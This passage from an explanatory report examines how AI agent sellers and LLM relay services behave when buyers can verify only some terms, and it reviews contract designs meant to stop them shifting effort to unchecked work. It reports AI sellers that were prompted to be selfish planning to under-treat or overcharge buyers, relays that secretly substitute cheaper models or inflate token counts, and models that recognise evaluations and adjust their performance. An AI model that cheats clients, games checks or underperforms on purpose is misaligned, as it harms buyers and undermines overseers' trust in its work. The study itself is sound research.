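| Competing, recognisable sellers | 64% | 36% | 10% | 19% | 62% | 66% |

Verification did not noticeably increase under-treatment. Among random pairs, the under-treatment rate rose from 53% to 60%, but the difference is not statistically significant, and in the other markets the rate was lower with verification. Random pairs do show a slight hint of diversion, since 27% of sellers treated every buyer properly without verification and only 16% did with it.

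Over-treatment is a better candidate for the shift in defection. With verification, it was more common in three of the four markets and responded more strongly to prices, as expected if over-treating had become the only way to collect the higher price. But sellers rarely posted a price gap above 4, so money can't explain most of the over-treatment.

Envy may explain some of the over-treatment. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller earns 2 from either treatment. A buyer with a small problem gains 6 from honest treatment but only 2 from over-treatment, so a seller who dislikes earning less than the buyer can over-treat to make their gains equal without earning any less. Among random pairs with verified treatment, sellers who posted these prices over-treated 38% of the time.

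Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2016), in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, used sellers' social preferences to explain why verification helped so little. In new experiments, fewer than a quarter of sellers behaved as the standard theory assumes, maximising their own earnings and helping the buyer when it cost them nothing. Many cared about equality or the total gain, and a few were spiteful. The theory predicts that sellers will treat buyers as badly as possible when there is no rule, so kind sellers can only raise service above the prediction, but it predicts perfect service under verification with equal margins, where envious or spiteful sellers can only lower it.

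Liability worked much better than verification. Among random pairs, liability raised the share of buyers who traded from 45% to 82% and the share of possible gains achieved from 18% to 84%. Verification changed both shares little. Liability also raised the average price paid from 7.08 to 7.77.

Liability ended under-treatment without making overcharging much worse. Among random pairs, overcharging fell from 88% without a rule to 75% under liability when sellers were anonymous, and rose from 62% to 70% when buyers could recognise them. Letting buyers recognise sellers therefore cut overcharging by 26 percentage points without a rule, but by only 5 under liability. Perhaps buyers who were sure of a cure kept less track of who had overcharged them, in which case a formal guarantee had weakened an informal one. The differences are small, though, and Dulleck and colleagues did not set out to test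 this.

### Markets of AI agents

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran the same market with agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Default sellers received no objective. The prompts told selfish sellers to maximise their own payoff, fair sellers to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, and total-payoff sellers to maximise the combined payoff of buyer and seller.

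Erlei and Meub simulated 600 one-round markets, 50 for each combination of rule and objective. Each seller decided how it would treat all four buyers before learning who had chosen it, so the data include its intentions even if nobody bought anything.

Without a rule, buyers avoided every kind of seller except the total-payoff sellers, whose prices averaged 2 and 6. The buyers were right to avoid the default and selfish sellers, who always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price, but wrong to avoid the fair sellers, who mostly planned to be honest.

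Verification ended overcharging, but the default and selfish sellers still planned widespread under-treatment. Buyers also misjudged the prices. The default sellers charged 4 and 7 on average, earning 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one. A buyer who noticed this would expect to gain only 1 and stay out, yet every buyer entered. The selfish sellers charged 5 and 9, earning 3 on either treatment. In theory the equal profits should have reassured buyers, but none entered. Their distrust was justified, since these sellers planned to under-treat despite gaining nothing by it.

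Liability led every buyer to enter the market. The default and selfish sellers kept overcharging where they could, which transferred money from buyers to sellers without wasting any.

Erlei and Meub then left out liability and ran 15 markets per condition, each lasting 16 rounds. Prices fell and most buyers learned to enter. The table shows the share of big problems that sellers under-treated, alongside the figures for people in Dulleck and colleagues' competitive markets.

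| Sellers | Anonymous: no rule | Anonymous: verified | Recognisable: no rule | Recognisable: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 53% | 64% | 36% |
| AI, default | 100% | 100% | 87% | 99% |
| AI, selfish | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| AI, fair | 2% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| AI, total payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

A sentence in the prompt evidently affected under-treatment far more than verification did. But sellers given kind instructions can lose money, and a company is unlikely to keep running an agent that does. Total-payoff sellers lost about 1 per round without verification, but made a profit of 0.3 to 0.4 with it because they charged more.

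In six of the eight comparisons between AI markets, the group's total income was lower with verification than without it. Among anonymous default sellers, it fell from 14.6 to 8.0 per round, out of a possible 24. Erlei and Meub conclude that verification often makes these markets worse, but this fall seems to have happened because fewer of the buyers who traded had small problems. Under both rules, almost every seller gave the cheap treatment, which cures only small problems. Without verification, buyers who traded paid 4.66 on average and came out 1.61 ahead, so about 63% of them must have received the 10 for a cure. With verification, they paid 2.70 and came out 1.32 ahead, which implies about 40%.

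The share of small problems should have been half in both markets. If it had been, the same amount of trade would have produced total income of about 10.7 without verification and 11.9 with it. The data therefore give little reason to think verification harmed this market.

### Human buyers and AI sellers

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) earlier used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one-round markets. When Claude played both sides, every buyer entered the market when there was liability, and none did otherwise.

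Without a rule, human buyers trusted human sellers more than they trusted selfish Claude agents. Among about 300 human sellers and 300 human buyers, 66% of buyers entered the market without a rule and 78% entered with liability. Only about 30% of these sellers planned to cheat anyone. When the sellers were selfish Claude agents, 44% to 50% of human buyers entered without a rule, but with liability they entered as often as with human sellers.

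In one case, verification gave these buyers a false sense of security. Erlei showed some of the Claude sellers 300 earlier decisions by human buyers, along with the prices those buyers had seen. With verified treatment, these agents then charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. They earned 2 on either, so they had no financial reason to cheat. These prices attracted 67% of buyers, about as many as human sellers did. A buyer who expected honest service could expect to gain 4 on average, but the agents always gave the cheap treatment, which left buyers with an average gain of 1.

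Erlei also let human sellers hand their decisions to Claude and choose its objective. Most did, and the most popular objectives were maximising the seller's own payoff and maximising the total payoff. When buyers could see each seller's chosen objective, the share who entered without a rule rose from 66% to 80%, and market efficiency rose from 52% to 74%. The share of buyers who chose a selfish agent fell from 53% to 11%. Disclosing the objective works only if buyers can believe it, since a selfish seller would otherwise claim to be kind.

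### Why these markets reveal little about diversion

The under-treatment by default and selfish AI sellers is almost entirely residual defection. They already under-treated between 87% and 100% of big problems when nobody verified anything, so under-treatment could not increase much.

Under-treatment had room to change in only a few groups, and it moved in different directions. With verification, it rose from 87% to 99% among recognisable default sellers and from 3% to 13% among recognisable total-payoff sellers. It fell slightly among fair sellers and anonymous total-payoff sellers. Each group had 15 markets, and prices also changed, so something other than the rule could easily have caused these differences.

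The results from Erlei's Claude agents hint more strongly at such a shift. Fair sellers were mostly honest without a rule, but under-treated about half of the time when treatment was verified. Fairness is hard to credit for this, because an under-treated buyer pays without being cured. Total-payoff sellers were also honest without a rule, but overcharged 92% of the time under liability. Overcharging doesn't change the total payoff, so their objective gave them no reason to overcharge or to avoid it.

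Both shifts look like diversion, but sellers also posted different prices under different rules, and the liability prompt told them they had a legal duty to solve the problem. Either difference might have affected their choices. The under-treatment pattern didn't recur with the GPT-5.1 agents, among whom fair sellers hardly ever under-treated, with or without verification.

A better experiment would use sellers that under-treat some but not all buyers. It would fix the prices, give every group the same sequence of problems and assign the rule at random. It would also hold constant the temptation to under-treat, which ordinary verification reduces from 4 to 4 − g. Enforcing honest bills only for buyers with small problems could do this. A seller could still gain 4 by under-treating a big problem, but would lose its income from overcharging. If under-treatment rose, the lost income would be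 the likely reason.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 40% to 50%, the researchers would need about 390 independent decisions under each rule. Sixteen rounds in one market would count as far fewer than 16 independent decisions, because the agents read the history of earlier rounds.

That experiment would show whether sellers make up lost income by cheating elsewhere, but not whether they move effort between tasks, because sellers in these markets spend nothing to learn what each buyer needs and are never wrong about it. To test for that, the researchers could charge tokens both for diagnosing the problem and for proving which treatment the seller gave. They could then compare how accurate the diagnoses are when the seller pays for the proofs from their own token budget and when the buyer pays for them separately.

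Each of Erlei's two studies also used a single language model, whose motives came from a sentence in the prompt. The prompts for the AI-only markets asked the model to pretend to be a participant in an experiment. An agent working for a real company would have longer instructions and training on real tasks, and might be more or less honest.

### Guaranteeing results outside the laboratory

If liability works so well, the client in the sales-data contract might prefer to guarantee the result and leave the choice of model to the contractor, but then someone has to prove the result was bad. Dulleck and colleagues give the example of pain, which a patient can feel but a court can't measure. The result may also depend on the buyer. If a shop changes the format of its files after delivery and sales disappear, the contractor can reasonably blame the shop.

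When fault is hard to prove, a larger guaranteed payment can make up for the cases the client cannot prove. Suppose a lost batch of sales costs the client 1,000 euros, and the client can prove the contractor's fault in half of such cases. The contractor must promise 2,000 euros for the guarantee to cover the loss on average. But the contractor may not have that much money, and courts in some countries refuse to enforce penalties far above the actual loss.

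Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, argues that AI could make all this harder. If the client's checking agent runs on the same underlying model as the contractor, it is likely to miss the same mistakes, so the failures that remain are the ones the client is least able to prove. If the client could prove only one failure in five, the promised payment would have to be 5,000 euros. Bauer chose these figures instead of estimating them from real contracts, and excludes work that a program can check with certainty. A program can check that every sale appears in the final table, for example, so the contractor could guarantee this fairly cheaply. A guarantee that the contractor's program handles every odd record sensibly would be much harder to enforce.

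## Observed behaviour in AI services and agent registries

Many companies already buy answers generated by language models. They see the text and the bill, but usually can't tell which model produced the text or how many tokens it used. Researchers have begun to measure how sellers behave in these markets, and how AI agents behave in public registries where they advertise and receive ratings.

### Paying by the token

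A buyer who pays by the token can't see how the model split its answer into tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider can instead report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four tokens, although the buyer receives the same word.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the provider charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 per million on computing. On a million such answers, an honest provider that reports two tokens per answer earns $20 − $8 = $12. One that falsely reports four tokens per answer earns $40 − $8 = $32, because the extra tokens add revenue but no computing costs.

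A buyer could catch crude overcharging if the provider had to disclose how likely the model was to produce each token, since a model would rarely split "Damascus" into four tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that, with that disclosure, it is computationally hard to find the most profitable split that still looks plausible. They also show, using open models, that a provider could still overcharge profitably without finding that split. They do not show that any provider does so.

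Their remedy is to charge by the character. If two ways of splitting a word cost different amounts, the provider gains by reporting the more expensive one, so every split must cost the same. The provider could report "Dam" as three single letters, so the price of "Dam" must equal the combined price of those letters. If all characters have the same price, the price of any piece of text must be that price times the number of characters. At $2.50 per million characters, a million answers of "Damascus" bring in $20 however the provider splits the word.

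The provider's profit then varies from token to token. At these prices, a million one-character tokens earn the provider $2.50 and cost it $4, while a million five-character tokens earn $12.50. A provider can keep its average profit unchanged by basing the new price on the average length of its tokens.

Charging by the character makes the length of the visible answer a verifiable term, but several other terms remain unverifiable. Artola Velasco and colleagues mention another option, payment for performance, which Saig and colleagues proposed to discourage providers from secretly running cheaper models.

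| Unit of payment | What the buyer can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Token | That the bill equals the reported count times the price | The true count, padding and the choice of model |
| Character | The length of the visible text | Padding, the choice of model and the length of any hidden reasoning |
| Measured performance | The score on the agreed measure | Any quality the measure leaves out |

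### Testing which model answered

Attestation can show which model a provider is running, but few buyers have access to it. The rest can only compare a service's answers with those of the official model. Knowing which model is running matters most with relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models, often at a discount. A relay can profit by advertising an expensive model and secretly running a cheaper one.

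*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of the first such tests, which had serious limits. Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared text samples from a service with those from a reference model. In 2025, Cai and colleagues found that simple comparisons like this can fail, because the same model gives somewhat different answers depending on how a provider runs it. A test by Zhu and colleagues works only if the auditor has a copy of the reference model, so it can't be used for models whose weights are secret.

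Miao and colleagues' own test, from October 2026, relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. When asked to pick a number or a colour, each model gives some answers more often than others, and these differ between models. The auditor asks a relay five such questions, 50 times each, and compares the frequency of each answer with its frequency among 1,000 stored answers to the same question from a trusted source. A statistical test then gives the probability that differences at least this large would arise by chance.

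In controlled trials, Miao and colleagues substituted each of 16 models for each of the others. For the four advertised models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit. In simulations, it also identified the substitute almost every time if the substitute was one of the candidates.

A failed test doesn't prove substitution, however. When Miao and colleagues kept the right model but added instructions that restricted its style or format, the test flagged DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time. A relay that adds its own instructions to every request could therefore fail the test while running the model it advertises.

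*KBF* (2026) describes a test that seems less sensitive to such changes. The test uses factual questions near the limit of what a model knows, where each model has its own pattern of right and wrong answers. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a seller money. It raised no false alarms in 16 trials with honest services, or in 30 more in which the researchers varied the instructions and settings.

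### How often real services fail

Three studies have applied tests like these to services that anyone can buy. An endpoint in the table is one model offered by one service.

| Study | What it tested | How many it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers | 11 (46%) |
| *KBF* | 28 endpoints on six relay platforms | 7 (25%), two of them borderline |
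| Wu and colleagues | 20 relays, each selling one or both of two models | 9 (45%) |

These are rates of failed tests, and the rate of actual substitution may be lower or higher. None of the studies used a random sample of services, so the percentages don't describe the whole market.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied what they call shadow APIs, which resell well-known models in places where the official service is unavailable or expensive. They found 17 of these services used in 187 academic papers and tested three popular ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official service but only about 37% through the resellers.

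Zhang and colleagues' figure of 46% comes from a fingerprinting method called LLMmap, which may flag honest endpoints too often. *KBF* tested LLMmap on 16 honest endpoints, and it wrongly flagged five. At that rate, seven or eight of Zhang and colleagues' 24 endpoints would have failed even if all the resellers were honest. This estimate is rough, because *KBF* was comparing LLMmap with its own method and may have set it up differently. False positives also can't explain the collapse in medical accuracy.

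In the most recent measurements, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *What the Middleman Delivers*) put the same questions to 20 relays and to the official services. They chose questions that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 usually answers correctly and cheaper models often miss. At the two worst relays, requests for Claude Opus 5 returned correct answers about 41% of the time, compared with 99% or more at the official service.

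Wu and colleagues avoid calling this substitution. In an early pilot, Opus's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 when they removed an instruction about refusals. Something else may also have changed, but hidden instructions could evidently account for part of a large gap. Passing the test does not guarantee honesty either. In simulations, the test always detected a much weaker model that supplied a quarter of the answers, but it was less reliable when the substitute was closely related to the advertised model.

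Cheaper services failed more often. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). *KBF* offers a closer comparison because seven platforms sold the same Claude models at two prices. For Claude Opus 4.6, the test flagged the cheaper version on five platforms and the more expensive version on one. A seller with a thin margin has more to gain from cutting costs, though cheaper versions may also differ for reasons other than dishonesty.

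Buyers can't rely on an old test result. Wu and colleagues repeated their tests 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. Nine failed both times, five failed only the first time and two only the second. One relay that charged the official price went from matching the official GPT-6 Astra to scoring 25 percentage points below it. It answered one question about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature correctly some of the time, and at other times replied that the prize had not yet been awarded. This suggests an older model was answering some requests.

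### Accurate sums and doubtful quantities

Wu and colleagues also checked the arithmetic in the relays' bills, which a buyer can do too. At all six relays that let customers query their balance automatically, the charge equalled the reported number of tokens times the listed price, to the cent.

The number of tokens is harder to check. Five relays reported at least 4,200 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. For one question, the official service counted 36 tokens, while three relays each counted more than 4,400. These relays may have added long instructions of their own, which would be a real cost, or they may have inflated the count. Wu and colleagues could check the balance of only one of the five, and it did charge for the extra tokens.

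That relay's record looks like what diversion would produce. Its arithmetic was perfect, its token count was unexplained, and Claude Opus 5 answered only 42% of the questions correctly there in the first round. But the relay might have done the same if nobody could check its arithmetic, in which case the defection is residual. It also may not have defected at all, since one set of hidden instructions could both lengthen the input and worsen the answers. All five relays with large surpluses failed the answer test in both rounds, which is equally consistent with a common cause of this kind and with some relays being dishonest about everything.

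Relays also sometimes break terms that are easy to check. Wu and colleagues told the models not to use any tools, such as web search. In the first round, four relays still returned a total of 30 requests to use a tool, 24 of them from one relay. The official services never did this, and neither did the relays in the second round. The buyer's software can refuse such requests. Wu and colleagues also checked 3,332 answers about code and software installation for harmful additions and confirmed none.

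### Ratings in agent registries

When buyers can't verify quality, they often rely on a seller's reputation. Unlike the parties in the earlier example, who dealt monthly, a client that needs only one job can't threaten to end a long relationship, but it can leave a rating for later clients. The rating can discourage careless work only if those clients have reason to believe it.

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording such information about AI agents on public blockchains, which are shared databases that no single company controls. It has three registries. One lists agents and their services, another collects ratings, and the third is meant to record independent checks of the agents' work. A checker might, for instance, repeat the work or supply a proof or a hardware report.

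Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected the records from three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 to 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents, but most registrations were little more than placeholders. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file and at least one declared service. A declared service may not work, so the share of usable agents could be lower.

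The ratings were in worse condition:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of submitting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

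Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. This suggests coordination without proving it, since unrelated people might withdraw money from the same exchange. But the largest groups also gave similar scores to many agents and reused the same labels, which looks more like an automated campaign than separate customers.

Even honest ratings would be hard to use. Some reviewers score out of 5 and others out of 100 under the same label, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars where a reader might expect a score. On each of the three blockchains, at most 1.3% of ratings came with evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had made a payment of the type agents commonly use, although some of the others may have tried free services or paid in another way.

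Sun and colleagues found a similar lack of evidence among the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum. Of the 219 documents attached to ratings that they could read, none identified a task in the fields they searched, and only two referred to a payment in a standard form. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) reports that Mafrur and Khusumanegara also found many registrations but little activity. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 386,665 registered agents and 527,270 ratings across 26 networks. One network had 62% of the agents but only 2% of the ratings.

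A contractor in such a registry has little to lose by neglecting the untested records, because a bad rating is hard to notice among the fake ones and a good one costs a few cents at most. The registry of independent checks might have offered better evidence, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of it on the three blockchains by May 2026. Reputation can also fail because sellers disappear. Of the 17 unofficial resellers Zhang and colleagues studied, 15 belonged to individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves, and four had closed by the time the study appeared.

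ERC-8004 enforces one rule about ratings, that an agent's registered owner can't rate it. Owners may have responded by rating their agents from other accounts. If so, the rule changed how they cheated but may not have made them cheat more, since without it they could have rated their agents openly. Nobody can tell how many of the fake ratings the rule displaced to other accounts without comparing ERC-8004 to a similar registry that lacks the rule.

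### Before and after a check

None of these studies compares the same service before and after someone introduced a check. They record how sellers behave when buyers can verify some terms and not others, so they can't show whether checking shifts defection to the unverifiable terms or whether sellers would have defected on those terms anyway.

Some registries offer "skills", packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities, and scan them for security problems. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that say they run such scans. The scans clearly miss a good deal, but without figures from before they began, we cannot tell whether they reduced the number of malicious skills, left it unchanged or changed the kinds that people upload.

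The closest case to a before-and-after comparison involves Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. Moonshot publishes the models' weights, so other companies can run them and sell access. After complaints about quality, it began publicly testing these companies on tool calls, which are a model's structured requests to use another program. In its *K2 Vendor Verifier* results from 15 November 2025 for the Kimi K2 Thinking model, the share of tool calls in the correct format ranged from 83% to 100%.

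Most of these failures were probably mistakes. Moonshot AI blames some of them on outdated software. The programs vLLM and SGLang also did poorly on some of the tests, and they are free, so there is no profit in cheating. One company, DeepInfra, scored 100% with one Kimi model and 87% with another on the same day, which a technical fault explains more easily than a policy of saving money.

Public testing can help correct such faults. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran Moonshot's test and investigated the problems with tool calls. It recommends versions of the Kimi models with an updated chat template, the file that formats a conversation for the model. This repairs the quality that was tested but doesn't show whether anything untested became worse.

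Moonshot has since broadened its tests to cover images, long answers and programming. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* predicts that a public ranking will encourage companies to care more about accuracy, but gives no before-and-after figures. To check whether testing tool calls shifted defection to untested features, a researcher would need measurements of features such as long answers from when Moonshot tested only tool calls.

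Researchers could run a cleaner experiment on relays. They could first secretly measure token counts and answer quality, then tell a random half of the relays that they will publish comparisons of the token counts. If answers became worse only at those relays, the new check would be the likely cause. Researchers would need many more than 20 relays to detect anything but a large effect, since 7 of Wu and colleagues' 35 combinations gained or lost a flag within 18 days without any new check.

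## Contract designs meant to limit diversion

A client hiring a contractor today must choose its terms without waiting for such experiments. It can pay less for passing the tests, leave a checkable term unspecified, or demand a guaranteed result. It can also change who does the work or who owns the program, make its checks unpredictable, divide the job into parts that software can check, or have an AI model judge the rest.

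### Separate contractors for measurable and unmeasurable work

If pay for the tests draws a contractor away from the untested records, the client can give the records to another contractor, which earns nothing from the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 model supports this when extended to two identical workers and many small tasks. In the best arrangement, one worker does the tasks that are easiest to measure, under strong incentives, and the other does the rest, under weaker ones. The employer can then reward the measurable tasks without drawing effort from the other tasks.

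The home contractor example illustrates the gain. Each contractor willingly does one unit of work, and a contractor's cost is ½T² − T, where T is their total work. The client's benefit is 4√(t₁t₂), where t₁ is work on the tests and t₂ is care over the untested records. If two contractors receive fixed fees and each divides their time evenly, the joint surplus is 5. If the client rewards both for the tests, both abandon the records and the benefit falls to zero. If one contractor works only on the tests and is paid 1 per unit of work, while the other looks after the records for a fixed fee, the surplus rises to 6.16.

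For the sales-data job, one contractor could write the program and earn its fee by passing the tests, and another could search the shops' files for odd records and read the code. Evidence from the German bank weakly supports dividing the work this way, since the bank's loan profits fell only in small branches, where employees didn't specialize.

Many jobs don't divide this neatly. Holmstrom and Milgrom accept that a worker paid for output may always be able to trade attention to detail for speed. The contractor that writes the program decides what happens to a sale with a missing date, often in the same lines of code that pass the tests. The other contractor can report a problem, but the programmer still needs a reason to fix it.

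The fixed fee also relies on the second contractor's willingness to make an effort. If it skips everything it can get away with skipping, the client pays two fees and the records are no safer. If both contractors run on the same language model, they may overlook the same records.

### Ownership of the program

Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse a worker who divides effort between producing output, which the employer can measure, and looking after an asset, such as a machine, whose change in value nobody can measure. If the employer owns the asset, the worker has little reason to maintain it, and any reward for output would lead the worker to neglect it, so the best pay is a fixed wage. A worker who owns the asset has a reason to look after it, and may do so at the expense of output unless output pays well.

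In the worked example with s = 0.5, suppose task 2 is keeping the code easy to change. Each unit of this work is worth 2 to whoever owns the program.

| Owner and pay | Work on the tests | Work on maintainability | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client owns it and pays a fixed fee | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Contractor owns it and earns nothing for the tests | 0 | 3.00 | 4.50 |
| Contractor owns it and earns a rate of 1 for the tests | 0.67 | 2.67 | 4.67 |

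These figures leave out risk. An owner gains or loses when the asset's value changes for reasons outside the owner's control, and a contractor that dislikes risk will want compensation for bearing it. At a rate of 1, contractor ownership remains better as long as that compensation is less than 2.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite two patterns that fit the theory. Electronics firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent representatives, when they found it hard to measure each person's sales. At McDonald's and Burger King, franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of otherwise very similar company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentives. Neither pattern comes from an experiment, and firms may choose between employees and independent sellers for other reasons.

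A language model doesn't own property or pay repair bills, so the owner would have to be the company that operates the contractor. That company could keep the program and sell the client a finished table every day for a fixed monthly price. Tangled code would then raise the company's own costs. The company would also gain nothing by using its paid database where a free one would do, because the client would no longer pay for it.

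Letting the company own the program does less to encourage careful handling of unusual records, because the client bears the loss if undated sales vanish from the table, whoever owns the program. It also makes the client dependent on the company, which could raise its price or close. A right to buy the program at an agreed price would limit this risk, but it would also weaken the company's reason to maintain the code well, because the client could then buy well-kept code cheaply.

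### Limits on competing activities

An employer can also encourage a task by removing whatever competes with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider private activities that an employer can ban but can't easily ration, such as personal phone calls at work. If the worker earns a rate *a* for each hour of work, he spends time on the private activity until another hour of it would be worth less than *a* to him. The employer should allow the activity if its total value to the worker exceeds the value of what he would have produced in the same hours.

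Suppose an hour on the job is worth 1 to the employer, and t hours of the private activity are worth √t to the worker. At a pay rate of 0.4, he spends 1.56 hours on the activity. It is worth 1.25 to him, less than the 1.56 the employer loses, so a ban is best. At a rate of 0.8, he spends only 0.39 hours on it. It is then worth about 0.63 to him, more than the employer loses, so the employer should allow it. Bans therefore suit jobs in which performance is too hard to measure for a high pay rate to be practical.

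Such a ban can exclude a valuable option because that option would attract too much attention. The client might forbid the contractor's own products for this reason, even though the contractor's database would occasionally be the best choice. A program can check compliance with this clause, and the clause removes one source of self-interest without requiring anyone to judge the contractor's reasons.

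Forbidding outside work makes less sense for AI agents than for people. A person has limited hours, but a company can run another copy of its agent for another client, so banning other jobs wouldn't add any tokens to this one. In a fixed-price job, the company keeps more money when its agent uses fewer tokens, which gives it a reason to do less careful work. The client could instead pay for a set number of tokens directly and take back any that remain. The company would then save nothing by stopping early, but it would still have no financial reason to use the tokens well.

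### Unpredictable checks

A client that can't afford to examine every job can examine a few without warning. Suppose the contractor saves 10 by neglecting the untested records, and the client catches such neglect with probability 0.2. On average, the contractor loses 0.2 times the penalty, so neglect stops paying only when

0.2 × penalty ≥ 10, which means a penalty of at least 50.

If the contractor has only a fee of 30 to lose, the client must instead raise the probability to one in three. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose that contractors deposit a bond in escrow before they start, which makes a larger penalty possible. The client has a fixed period to challenge the work by posting a matching bond. If an automatic procedure can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides it.

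Bonds tie up money, which may keep small contractors out of the market. They can also discourage a client from complaining. If the losing side in a dispute forfeits its bond of 50, a client with a 70% chance of winning would still forfeit 15 on average, so it may let minor breaches pass.

Audits can also punish the innocent. Let q be the probability that a careless contractor pays the penalty and f the probability that a careful one does. Care then pays if

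(q − f) × penalty ≥ 10.

With q = 0.2 and f = 0.05, the penalty must be at least 67. A careful contractor then pays an average of 3.3 per job in penalties and will presumably add this to its price. For a term that no audit can judge, careful and careless contractors are equally likely to pay the penalty, so q − f is zero and no penalty is large enough to deter carelessness. For example, an auditor who finds a flaw missing from the handover note usually can't tell whether the contractor had noticed it.

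The client can make part of this term auditable by planting a flaw that any diligent contractor would find, but the flaw has to look genuine. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which language models recognised that they were being tested, and research in which models adjusted their performance on evaluations. Random samples of the shops' real records avoid this problem, but the client then has to work out the right answers itself.

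#### When to announce the test

Secret tests make it harder for a contractor to write code that recognises them. They may also encourage the contractor to look for mistakes unprompted, as happened when developers trained a Nemotron coding agent on hidden tests. But secrecy can spread a weak threat across so much of the work that it has no effect.

Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) compares exams with speed traps. Police who can watch only a few roads may deter more speeding if they announce which ones. Suppose the shops' files contain ten kinds of odd record, neglecting any one kind saves the contractor 10, and the client can afford to check two. The table shows how many kinds the contractor will handle properly if it cares only about money.

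| Penalty for each neglected kind that the client finds | Client announces which two it will check | Client keeps them secret |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 0 |
| 50 | 2 | 10 |

Lazear argues that incentives need to be concentrated on people for whom the required action is hard or expensive. For pupils who find learning hard, this means announcing exactly what the test requires. By the same reasoning, a client should announce its checks when care is expensive and penalties are low. The contractor in the top row would have neglected all ten kinds anyway, so announcing checks on two of them diverts no effort. A contractor willing to look after several kinds might move that effort to the two it knows the client will check.

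#### Hiding the weights

A client can also announce every measure but hide how much each one will count. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies an agent who has two measurable tasks and knows which is easier for him. The client doesn't know this and wants effort on both.

If pay rises linearly with performance, announced rates can't get both types of agent to do both tasks. To get an agent to do both, the principal must pay more for the task that agent finds harder. But an agent of the opposite type finds that task easier, so he would accept the same contract and do only that task. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't help, because at least one type will prefer the contract meant for the other.

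The principal can instead promise to toss a fair coin after the work is done to decide which task earns the higher rate. In a simplified example with invented numbers, an agent has 10 units of effort and earns 10 for each unit spent on the task that wins the toss and nothing for units spent on the other. Putting all his effort into one task earns him either 100 or nothing, while dividing it evenly earns him 50 for certain. An agent who dislikes risk will therefore tend to balance the tasks, even if he finds one slightly easier.

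Ederer and colleagues prove that such a scheme can beat every announced linear contract, for example when the agent finds one task only slightly easier than the other. It does worse if he has no private information about how hard he finds each task, if he hardly minds risk, or if the principal doesn't much need balanced effort. They acknowledge that a complicated announced contract could do even better, though it would be hard to describe and understand.

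The evidence cited for hiding scoring rules concerns the harm from known rules more than the benefit of hidden ones. Some American law schools cut their number of full-time students to raise the median test scores that count in a published ranking. This example shows that people exploit a scoring rule they know, but not how well a random one would work.

Random weights seem a poor fit for many AI contractors, because a company with thousands of small jobs is hardly affected by the risk and its agents will still favour the easier task. The method also requires both tasks to be measurable, so the client could use it to balance two sets of tests, but not to protect candour or anything else it cannot score.

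### Splitting a job until programs can check each part

Tomašev and colleagues suggest contract-first decomposition, which means designing the job around the available checks. A client's agent delegates a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, the agent keeps splitting the task until each piece can be verified by a method such as a proof or an automatic test.

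The sales-data program might be split into four pieces, for reading the files, standardising the dates, removing duplicates and merging the results. Each piece is easier to specify than the whole program, and when a check fails, the client knows which piece to return. Terms that once depended on goodwill become verifiable, so the contractor can neglect less without being detected.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes this design but reports no trial of it. Software is also an unusually favourable case. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that programs can verify software and that its errors appear quickly. In law, checking the work requires a qualified practitioner, and for a long-term plan there may be no correct answer to compare it with.

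#### Qualities of the whole

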